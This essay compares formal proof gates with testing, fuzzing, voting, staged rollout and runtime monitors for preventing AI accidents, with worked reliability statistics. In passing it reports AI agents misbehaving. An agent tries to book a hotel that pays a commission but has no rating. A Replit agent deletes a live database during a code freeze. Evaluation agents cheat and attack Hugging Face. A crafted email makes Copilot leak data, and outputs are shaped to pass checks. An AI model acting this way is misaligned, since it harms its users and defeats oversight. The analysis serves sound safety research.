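# Testing, fuzzing and redundancy compared with formal proof for preventing AI accidents

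## What is being compared, and what counts as an accident?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit has a stated property. People write the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, a program such as Lean or Rocq, accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The work used to be slow and expensive, and its best-known products are single critical pieces of software, such as a compiler or an operating-system kernel. Language models now find formal proofs in large numbers, and several research groups want to use proof gates, which let an AI's output take effect only if a checker accepts a formal proof that the output meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do.

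Software engineers already keep mistakes from doing damage without using formal proof. They test programs on generated inputs, run several versions and compare the answers, release changes to a few users first, and put automatic stops on running systems. Most of these methods are in daily use. Whether proof gates would add much depends on the kind of failure. Supporters often say proofs should work best against honest mistakes, where no attacker is involved. The accident case is the argument that proof gates are worth building because they prevent such mistakes.

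### How a proof gate works

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which anyone can inspect, that the AI or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A proof gate requires a formal proof, but this scheme is somewhat wider because it also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

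Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, worked the idea out for AI agents, that is, language models that act by calling tools such as a mailbox or a payment service. In their example a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The specification has three constraints: the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, it may send the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of 7 out of 10 or better. The world model is a set of descriptions of the tools, covering for instance what a booking can end up costing. The checking falls to a program called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and controls the agent's only channel to the outside. A booking goes like this:

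1. The agent proposes a call, say one night at the Hotel Aurora for up to 900 euros, and attaches a proof in Lean.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, using the constraints, the tool descriptions and what the agent can see. The agent has no say in the wording.
3. The checker goes through the proof.
4. If the proof holds, the Airlock makes the booking. If it fails, nothing runs and the agent receives the reason as an error message.

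Before trying the Aurora, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission and has no recorded rating. The statement to be proved is false for this hotel, so no proof passes, and the Airlock blocks the booking without any theory of the agent's motives.

C(s) means that state s satisfies the constraints, and D(i, s, s′) means that, according to the model, a call with input i that starts in state s can pass through state s′. For every compliant starting state s that fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′), and that the model allows at least one such s′. Without the second condition, a call outside the model's scope would meet the requirement automatically, because there would be no s′ to check.

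Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is quick, so the scheme can leave the search to an untrusted AI. People still have to trust the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes without proving, including the checker, the hardware, the surrounding software, the model and the specification. Ciliberto and colleagues give an example of a faulty specification. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match, and then every accepted call would respect the contract but the trip would be useless.

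Two variants matter later. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof about the program that checks an agent's actions, instead of a proof about each action. People write rules for the agent's tool calls in Lean, for example that an order must belong to the logged-in customer and that this customer must have confirmed this exact exchange. The program evaluates the rules at each call and denies the call if any evidence is missing. The proof, done once when the policy is built, shows that the program's decisions always agree with the formal meaning of the rules. Strictly speaking, this is a monitor proved to apply its rules correctly, but it serves much the same purpose as a gate, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. *GenDB-V* (2026) applies a gate to code instead of actions. An AI writes part of a database system together with proofs, and the code compiles for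 use only after a verification tool has accepted it. One proof then covers every later run of that code.

### The ordinary methods

A plain software test runs a program on an input somebody picked and compares the result with the expected one. The test's oracle is whatever decides whether the result was right, which may be a stored answer, a rule or a person.

Property-based testing checks a program's outputs against a general property instead of stored answers. A generator draws many valid inputs, and an oracle checks the property on each (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it looks for a smaller input that also fails, to help the programmer see what went wrong.

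Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes or other violations. In coverage-guided fuzzing, as *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) explains, the fuzzer takes a saved input, flips or replaces some of its bytes, runs the program, and keeps the new input if it reached code that earlier inputs had not. Crashes are a crude test of whether a program has misbehaved, so engineers add what *Orion* (2025) calls sanitizers, instrumentation that halts the program when it does something invalid, such as using memory it has already released.

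In N-version programming, separate teams build the same program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million, provided their failures are independent. When several redundant parts fail on the same input, this is called a common-mode failure. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports many such failures among programs written by AI.

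The remaining methods work on live systems. A staged rollout, also called a canary release, applies a change to a small share of users or machines first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls it standard practice in software engineering. Usually a trigger, such as a jump in the error rate, automatically restores the old version. A runtime monitor watches the running system and blocks, stops or reverses it when a rule is broken. Unlike a test, a monitor works on the actual input as the system handles it, but it can act only on rules that a program can evaluate in real time.

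### Every allowed input, or the inputs tried

Proofs and tests differ in how many inputs they cover. Let f be the program, pre(x) the condition that makes an input x valid, and P the property. A proof establishes, given its assumptions, that P(x, f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies pre(x). In Naziri and colleagues' account, a property-based test approximates this claim by checking a sample of inputs, because the full set is usually too large to go through. Fuzzing also shows only what the program did on the inputs that were run, and *Dissecting Software Graphs* (2026) contrasts this with the full set of behaviours the code permits.

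Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Property-based testing is at level 3, fuzzing at 4 or 5 depending on whether the tool looks inside the system, and formal proof at 9. They say a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. The ranking measures how strong a guarantee a method would give if it succeeded, not how many failures it prevents per hour of work, which an engineer with a budget would want to know.

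A flawed specification weakens both tests and proofs. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a sorting function returns its list in order. A function that loses half the elements passes if the rest are in order. One could also prove that this function meets the same specification for all inputs. The proof would rule out the possibility that some untried input breaks the stated property, but someone would still have to notice that the specification should also require the function to keep every element.

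A proof about actions in the world also depends on its model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved specification holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, the bound is 99 percent over 10,000 steps and 37 percent over a million steps. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof alone cannot show that.

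### Accidents, attacks, and outputs shaped to the check

A non-adversarial error is a failure that nobody, including the AI, was trying to cause. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses a similar notion, unintended harm during "benign, goal-directed use". In one of its cases, a developer asked a coding agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database without checking the size of the data or the price list. Nothing crashed, and the agent appeared to finish the job, but six months later a bill arrived for $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

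It helps to separate three situations by asking what selects the inputs or the outputs.

A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in ordinary use. Nobody picks these inputs to make the system fail, so inputs that cause failures turn up roughly in proportion to their probability in the profile, and it makes sense to speak of a failure rate.

An attacker searches for the input that breaks a system, so an input that would come up by chance once in a billion times can arrive tomorrow, and then again every minute. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares two cases from the summer of 2025. In the first, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without anyone clicking on anything malicious in it, though no customer harm was documented. A month later, with no attacker involved, a coding agent from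 Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything.

An output can also be shaped to the check without any outsider interfering, when the AI's training or instructions reward passing a test or a proof check. The outputs that come through are then the ones that pass, whether or not they are right. GenDB-V's builders guard against this by running the verifier in isolation against a fixed target, so that the AI cannot weaken the statement or prove something about a function nobody uses. The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) likewise rejects any change that weakens the claim or enlarges the trusted base, but the paper concedes that such filters stop only the tricks they were written for. Tests are partly protected if they generate their samples only when they run, because a program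 cannot be fitted to those samples, as *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out. The program can still be fitted to a weak property, as the sorting function that loses elements shows.

Published counts don't always separate these situations. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of AI-agent incidents and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 that did real-world harm. This is good evidence that accidents make up a large part of the publicly reported harm, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the actions that caused no incident. The "no attacker" category also includes more than accidents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were given an impossible task. They looked for a way to cheat, found one another through a shared internal system, and went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. It would be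 odd to call that attack an accident, even though no person directed it.

### An agent with a production database

Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent change its production database, the live one that the shop runs on. The agent makes 10,000 changes a day: it corrects addresses, issues refunds, merges duplicate accounts and occasionally restructures a table. Reviewing every change for one minute would take about twenty people working full time. If one change in 100,000 is harmful, the company will have one harmful change every ten days on average.

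Engineers would test the agent on a copy of the data. They would generate thousands of requests that resemble the real traffic, let the agent carry them out, and then check general properties, such as whether every order still belongs to an existing customer and whether any record the request didn't mention has disappeared. A fuzzer would feed the agent's scripts broken records, with impossible dates or stray quotation marks in names. Both methods would give the engineers confidence in a version of the agent, but neither would check the specific changes it makes later.

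Voting does check that change. Three separately built agents read the same request, and the change goes ahead if two of them propose it. This helps when one agent misreads a number, but much less when the request itself is misleading.

In a staged rollout, a new version of the agent would handle perhaps one percent of the requests for a week, or 100 changes a day, with a rule for stopping and someone authorized to stop it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that going back to the old version does not undo the new one's external effects. For agents that modify records, as this one does, it suggests that human approval or a shadow mode, where the agent proposes changes that don't take effect, may suit better. A runtime monitor would run permanently alongside the rollout and block, for example, any command that deletes more than 50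 records, while regular backups would let staff restore lost data.

A proof gate would hold each of the 10,000 changes until the agent proved that the specification's rules would still hold afterwards, whatever is in the parts of the database it cannot see. The rules might forbid deleting a customer who has open orders or refunding more than the customer paid. The world model would have to describe what each permitted command does to the tables, including side effects. Many of these proofs would be routine arithmetic. But the gate would still allow a refund to the wrong customer for an amount that customer had paid, because it breaks neither rule.

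The Replit deletion shows how much a safety proof depends on its model of the system. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline as a small project whose automated tests used the live database. An agent that fixed a bug and then ran the tests, as a careful programmer would, wiped 1,206 records. Current AI models did this in about half of the sessions, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests had their own temporary database. A gate whose model correctly recorded that the tests write to the live database would have refused the command. If its model had assumed a separate test database, as most people would, the proof would have succeeded and the tests would still have wiped the records. A gate can also refuse commands whose effects it cannot model at all, as Sankar and colleagues' system does with general shell commands, but then the agent cannot run the tests.

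Whether the retailer needs the proof gate depends on what harm the cheaper measures fail to prevent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects standard safety engineering to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on human ones, which would make such errors rare. Staff would also need to be able to restore the earlier state before the damage spreads. In the incident reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome involved files that nobody could fully recover, though people probably report permanent losses more often than ones they quickly repaired. If testing, voting, staged release and backups leave the retailer with a few harmful changes a year, and its staff can reverse nearly all of them, a proof gate would be justified as accident prevention only by errors that get past those measures,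 cannot be undone in time, and break a rule that someone had already written down for a correct model of the system.

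## Why would anyone want proofs against honest mistakes?

An online retailer can reverse most of its mistakes. People who argue for proof gates usually have in mind systems whose mistakes are harder to undo. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. Dalrymple and colleagues compare future AI systems to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, which must pass rigorous safety certification. Tegmark and Omohundro write almost entirely about attackers, while Dalrymple's group treats attacks and accidents together. Neither group argues the accident case separately, so each step of their arguments must be checked to see whether it still holds when nobody is attacking.

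### The argument, step by step

The argument for proofs starts with the faults that tests miss. Testers find examples of unsafe behaviour and developers fix them, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how many faults remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. But those users were looking for ways around the safeguards. When nobody is trying to cause a failure, a fault that months of realistic testing didn't reveal is probably rare.

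Even without an attacker, changing conditions can make test results unreliable. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this as evidence of a low failure rate on the same kind of roads. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the evidence may no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI will create new situations.

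A proof covers every case its model allows, however rarely each case comes up. Tegmark and Omohundro go further, using Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe. A powerful AI may well find it, and a malicious one would use it. The theorem shows only that a failure exists, so the argument relies on an attacker to find and trigger it. In ordinary use, that failure may come up once in ten thousand years, in which case the missing proof matters very little.

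Dalrymple and colleagues also give a historical example that involves no attackers. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering eventually cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence for understanding a system instead of relying on trial and error, but weaker evidence for machine-checked proof, which bridge engineers didn't use.

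Finally, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that people needed a "gargantuan effort" to prove properties of an operating-system kernel called seL4. They expected AI to take over the search for proofs, a forecast that has held up well, while the program that checks them stays small. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but splitting a proof into parts greatly shortens the search. If a proof of length 2n takes about 2²ⁿ steps to find, two halves of length n take about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million steps instead of a trillion. AI had already mastered similar searches in chess and Go, and by 2022 a system from Meta could prove 82.6 percent of a collection of Metamath theorems.

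Dalrymple and colleagues add that companies could spread the cost, because a specification and its verification methods might serve many AI systems, whereas a developer has to repeat safety tests for each new one. This argument applies to accidents as much as to attacks, provided the world the model describes stays much the same.

Tegmark gives a small example of the benefit in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is unusually well suited to proof because everyone agrees on the specification and the proof needs no model of the outside world.

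### Objections from a maker of testing tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library, and estimates that about a million developers use it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

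He objects first that nobody can prove much about an AI model itself. Even a small one contains a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the rounded numbers inside a computer as exact would simplify the work, but the conclusions would be about a different system. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that her approach doesn't need such proofs. The gate checks only what the AI proposes, so the AI can be any size. This answers the objection wherever someone can model an output's consequences. Ammann doesn't think it would work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

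Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is about the world model. Someone still has to show that the model used in a proof matches reality, so he thinks the proof only moves the problem. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He criticizes, for example, the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should run only with a proof of safety, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says he and Tegmark meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably refuse to make any others. That looks far more feasible, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence if the board approved it by mistake.

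Ammann's main answer is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can really happen, and probably much that can't. Her proposal also includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller when the two diverge. She adds that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down.

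Hatfield-Dodds replied that useful over-approximations of this kind aren't feasible, and that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The second point is hasty, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. But it is still important for accidents, because when the model is wrong, the monitor and the backup prevent the harm, and engineers can build both without a proof gate.

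Proof can still help with the switch to the backup. In a design Ammann describes, the verifier has to show only that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover over the next couple of steps, not that the main controller will be safe forever. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over while it can still recover.

Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is about replacing AI with proved software. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that neural networks would discover algorithms, which people would then run as conventional code with proofs and no loss of performance. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified tools, but he doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. People would keep using the better-performing systems, and somebody would still have to deal with their risks. He also doesn't think a tool that only gives advice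 would stay that way for long, because a user can put it in a loop that carries out the advice.

Ammann proposes something narrower than wholesale replacement. She would keep the powerful AI behind a gate and use it in areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about these closed domains when asked whether the method works, and about AI in general when asked why it matters. The narrower version could still be worth having for accident prevention, since a grid operator would welcome fewer blackouts whether or not the same method could control a general-purpose AI. But grid operators already use reliability engineering, so the method has to be compared with that.

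### Mars landers and viruses

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is also mainly about the gap between software and the world. Its best example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke.

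About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. If proofs had removed all the software failures and nothing else, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50 percent to about 40. Dickson stresses the remaining 80 percent of the risk, but ten percentage points is a large gain for a machine that nobody can go and repair. That figure is optimistic, though, because the specification may be wrong.

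Dickson doubts that anyone can model the more serious dangers. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating it in a whole human body for years. In 2022, the most researchers could simulate was about 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to start such a simulation don't exist either.

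Ammann replies that one can often rule out a harm without predicting everything else. To show that a virus can't infect people, a model could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, looking only at a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. She concedes that her larger plan for biosecurity is too hard for current technology, and that such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies. A laboratory might accept losing those therapies, but an agent that does routine office work would be much less useful if its gate blocked every harmless action that resembled a harmful one.

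Dickson and Ammann also disagree about what the proofs would guarantee. Dickson reads the advocates as promising a failure rate of zero in the physical world, which no engineer can deliver. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates. One could prove, for example, that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding a given temperature. Such a bound still depends on a model, but it can account for uncertainty in the model.

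Dickson also objects that a proof may describe a different machine from the one the user has. Ammann would link the proof to the user's machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. A mismatch is a smaller problem when there is no attacker, though a technician can still install the wrong version.

The disagreement between Dickson and Ammann that matters most for accidents is probably about who will write the models. A gate could have stopped the Replit deletion, for example, only if its model was right. Dickson accepts that AI helps find proofs but sees little sign that it will soon remove the harder work of modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI to draft models and generate surprising cases that expose gaps, with human experts checking the result.

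Dickson thinks proofs of critical code can give "greater confidence" that the software in power plants and water treatment works won't fail because of its own bugs. This is a narrow case for using proofs to prevent accidents, and neither critic rules it out.

### What Omohundro grants

In the discussion under Dickson's post, a hardware designer wrote that chip makers can formally verify only small parts of a design and need randomised tests for the rest, and asked Omohundro which kinds of testing he valued. Omohundro replied that in "non-critical and non-adversarial settings" testing gives real bounds on the probability of error, as long as the inputs in use have the same or nearly the same distribution as the test inputs. He thought this explained why so few software developers use formal methods, since testing works pretty well and they can fix the errors that show up later. He said the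 real trouble comes from attackers, who look for unusual inputs that nobody tested. He expected AI to make such attackers common, and therefore no longer considered testing adequate for final deployment.

When nobody is attacking and conditions are stable, a long record of successful tests is evidence about future failures, even though some untested input might still cause one. Omohundro's case for proving nearly everything therefore depends on there being attackers. Tegmark's fallback position also leaves room for testing. He says in his talk that general AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without being able to say what percentage of patients will have side effects. Drug companies get those percentages from trials, which are a form of testing.

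The word "non-critical" excludes some systems from Omohundro's concession, although he didn't define it. In a critical system, even one failure may be too many, in which case fixing errors as they appear won't work. The acceptable failure rate may also be so low that nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate it. Omohundro pointed out that hardware makers use formal methods more than software makers do because hardware errors cost much more to fix afterwards. That reasoning doesn't involve an attacker, and it is the best argument in the exchange for using proofs against accidents. It applies to systems that people can't easily repair or roll back.

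Omohundro also still wants to prevent accidents in general. In the same discussion he brought up the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which killed six people after a container ship lost power and struck a pier. He asked whether a better design of the ship or the bridge could have prevented it. Another commenter replied that a safe design isn't enough, because managers have to approve it without cutting essential features, shipwrights have to build it properly, and crews have to maintain it. Omohundro agreed that this is true today, but he expects robots and detailed digital records to bring manufacture and maintenance under formal rules as well. That would require a great deal of new infrastructure before it prevented any collisions.

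### ARIA changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work in business- and safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Demonstrating this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, aiming to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. Much of what goes wrong in such work is presumably ordinary error.

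In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why the programme was changing direction. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled the competition for that work shortly before applications closed. He favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

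Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for the change in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). One is the same rapid progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

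Cybersecurity comes first because Ammann sees an urgent need there and an unusually good chance of progress. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, put formally verified components into real systems, including a helicopter that carried people, and they withstood sustained attack by testers. The effort needed for proofs has always grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann hopes AI will change that. Dalrymple adds that the current programme needs results sooner and that feedback comes faster in information technology.

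None of these reasons implies that proofs are less useful against accidents. Ammann's starting concern is that AI writes software much faster than anyone can check it for correctness, which applies to honest bugs as well as security holes. She also lists energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as later areas of work. But the programme ends in late 2027 and focuses on cybersecurity first, so its early results will probably be more informative about attacks than about accidents.

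### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that people could find out:

- How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate, and how low does a particular system need? If testing can reach the required rate, calling the system critical adds little to the case for proof.
- How often do conditions in use drift away from the test conditions, and does anyone notice in time? The same drift can make a world model wrong, so proofs gain an advantage only if the model allowed for the change or its written assumptions make the change easier to spot.
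- What share of real accidents breaks a rule that someone could have written down beforehand? On Mars, software of any kind accounts for about a fifth of the risk. The share could be much higher for an agent that edits databases.
- Will AI make models and specifications cheap, as it is doing with proofs? Ammann expects substantial help soon, and Dickson thinks it may take a superintelligent AI.
- Do an AI's own mistakes turn up more or less at random? If training shapes them to pass the tests, Omohundro's concession about testing no longer covers them, even with no attacker anywhere.

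## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Simple algebra turns Omohundro's concession about testing into a numerical bound on the reliability that testing can demonstrate. This bound is often good enough for an online shop, but it falls short of what an airliner's flight controls need by a factor of many thousands.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails on each input with probability p, and testers draw n inputs independently from its operational profile. The chance that it handles all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes this unlikely, so if the system passes every test, the testers can reject every value of p that would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

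The retailer's agent makes 10,000 database changes a day. If it gets through 30,000 realistic trials without a harmful change, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is below one in 10,000. That still allows an average of up to one harmful change a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it. An agent that does harm once in 100,000 changes would pass this test about three times in four.

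| Harm rate to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 trials a day | Harm the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | one change a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | one every 10 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days | one every 100 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 820 years | one every 270 years |

Failures make the test longer. If one of the 30,000 trials produced a harmful change, the limit would rise to about 1.6 in 10,000. The retailer would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000.

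Here, "95 percent confident" means only that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean test would be at most 5 percent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The probability that this particular agent is below the limit also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

### Running the trials in parallel

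The 820-year figure is for a single stream of trials at the speed of real traffic. If the retailer ran 10,000 simulated shops at once, it would finish three billion trials in a month. At one cent a trial, that would cost $30 million, which is too much for a shop but not for a large AI company.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and they noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

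They allowed for an exception when testers can skip a system's idle time. A system that receives one input a day and needs only a tenth of a second to process it could in theory complete the required tests in about 16 months. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has no idle time to skip. The retailer's agent is in between. It makes a change about every nine seconds, but a language model may need minutes of computing for each one, so the retailer gains from running many copies, not from running each one faster.

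Computing has become far cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who had also written about these limits in 1993, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. Doubt about whether the simulator and the oracle are right then limits the engineers' confidence.

If the oracle detects only half of the harmful changes, three billion clean trials support a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n, which is a tolerable loss. But if it can't detect a certain kind of harm at all, such as a refund to the wrong customer, no number of trials can put a limit on it. False alarms are also a nuisance, because an oracle that wrongly flags one good change in a million would raise 3,000 of them in three billion trials, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

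### Fixing bugs until the rate is low enough

Repairing the faults found in testing lowers a program's failure rate, but the improvement slows as testing continues. This makes it hard to reach a very low failure rate by debugging and extrapolating the trend. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* analyses data from a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one machine, but across 5,000 machines it would cause an error about once a year.

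Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs. Removing six bugs from one of them had cut its failure probability from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. This estimate also assumes that every repair works. A bad repair can add a new fault, and the only way to check for one by testing is to run the program for a long time again.

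Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget, so no single limit applies to all software. They suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, didn't let engineers assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. By 2011, they thought requirements were moving in the wrong direction. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than its predecessor's.

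### What earlier evidence can add

Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability learns little from a test run without failures. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that after t hours without failure, such a person should give even odds that the next t hours will also pass without one. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, they would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

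People usually do know something beforehand. They may know how simple the design is, how the developers' earlier products have fared, or whether anyone has proved part of the system correct. Bayesian statistics combines this prior knowledge with test results, but the answer can depend heavily on assumptions that the assessor made up for convenience. Zhao and colleagues reduce that danger by asking for just two things. One is the probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some very good level ε. The other is a lowest possible failure rate, which drops out when the test is clean. They then assume the worst about everything else, namely that a good system is only as good as ε and a bad one is barely worse than the required rate p. After n clean trials, the probability that the system meets the requirement is at least

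θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the retailer is 90 percent sure before testing that the agent does harm at most once in a million changes, it needs about 7,500 clean trials to be 95 percent sure that the agent does harm at most once in 10,000. That is a quarter of the 30,000 trials the simple bound requires. A cautious assessor with poor prior evidence, who is only 10 percent sure before testing, needs about 52,000 trials, more than the bound requires.

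The saving is too small to make the one-in-a-billion claim practical to test. If the retailer started out 90 percent confident that the failure rate was a hundred times lower than that, it would still need about 755 million trials, or 207 years of traffic. If it started out 95 percent confident, it would need no trials, but then none of its confidence would come from testing.

For accidents, this is where a formal proof could help most. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind, rather than that it fails at some low rate. If a proof rules out every harmful change, and there is a 95 percent chance that its specification and model are right, the retailer has its 95 percent confidence without waiting 820 years. But the retailer needs a reason to believe the 95 percent figure. A record of past successes gives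 only modest support. Under the formula in the 1993 paper, a development method that has worked ten times out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of working the next time. Proofs lacked even that record, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

### How a clean record can mislead

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose the retailer starts selling to businesses, whose orders run to thousands of items and make up one percent of the traffic. The old trials included no such orders. If the agent mishandles all of them, the overall harm rate is about one in 100, even though the bound from the old trials was one in 10,000. Even when the requests are realistic, the trials are not a fair sample if training has tuned the agent to pass this kind of test.

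The trials also have to be independent. If 300 customers each supplied 100 nearly identical requests, the retailer has closer to 300 trials than 30,000, and the upper limit on the harm rate is about one percent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as good results come in. They also found that a clean record is sometimes weaker evidence of reliability than a record with a few failures. This is presumably because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are all alike.

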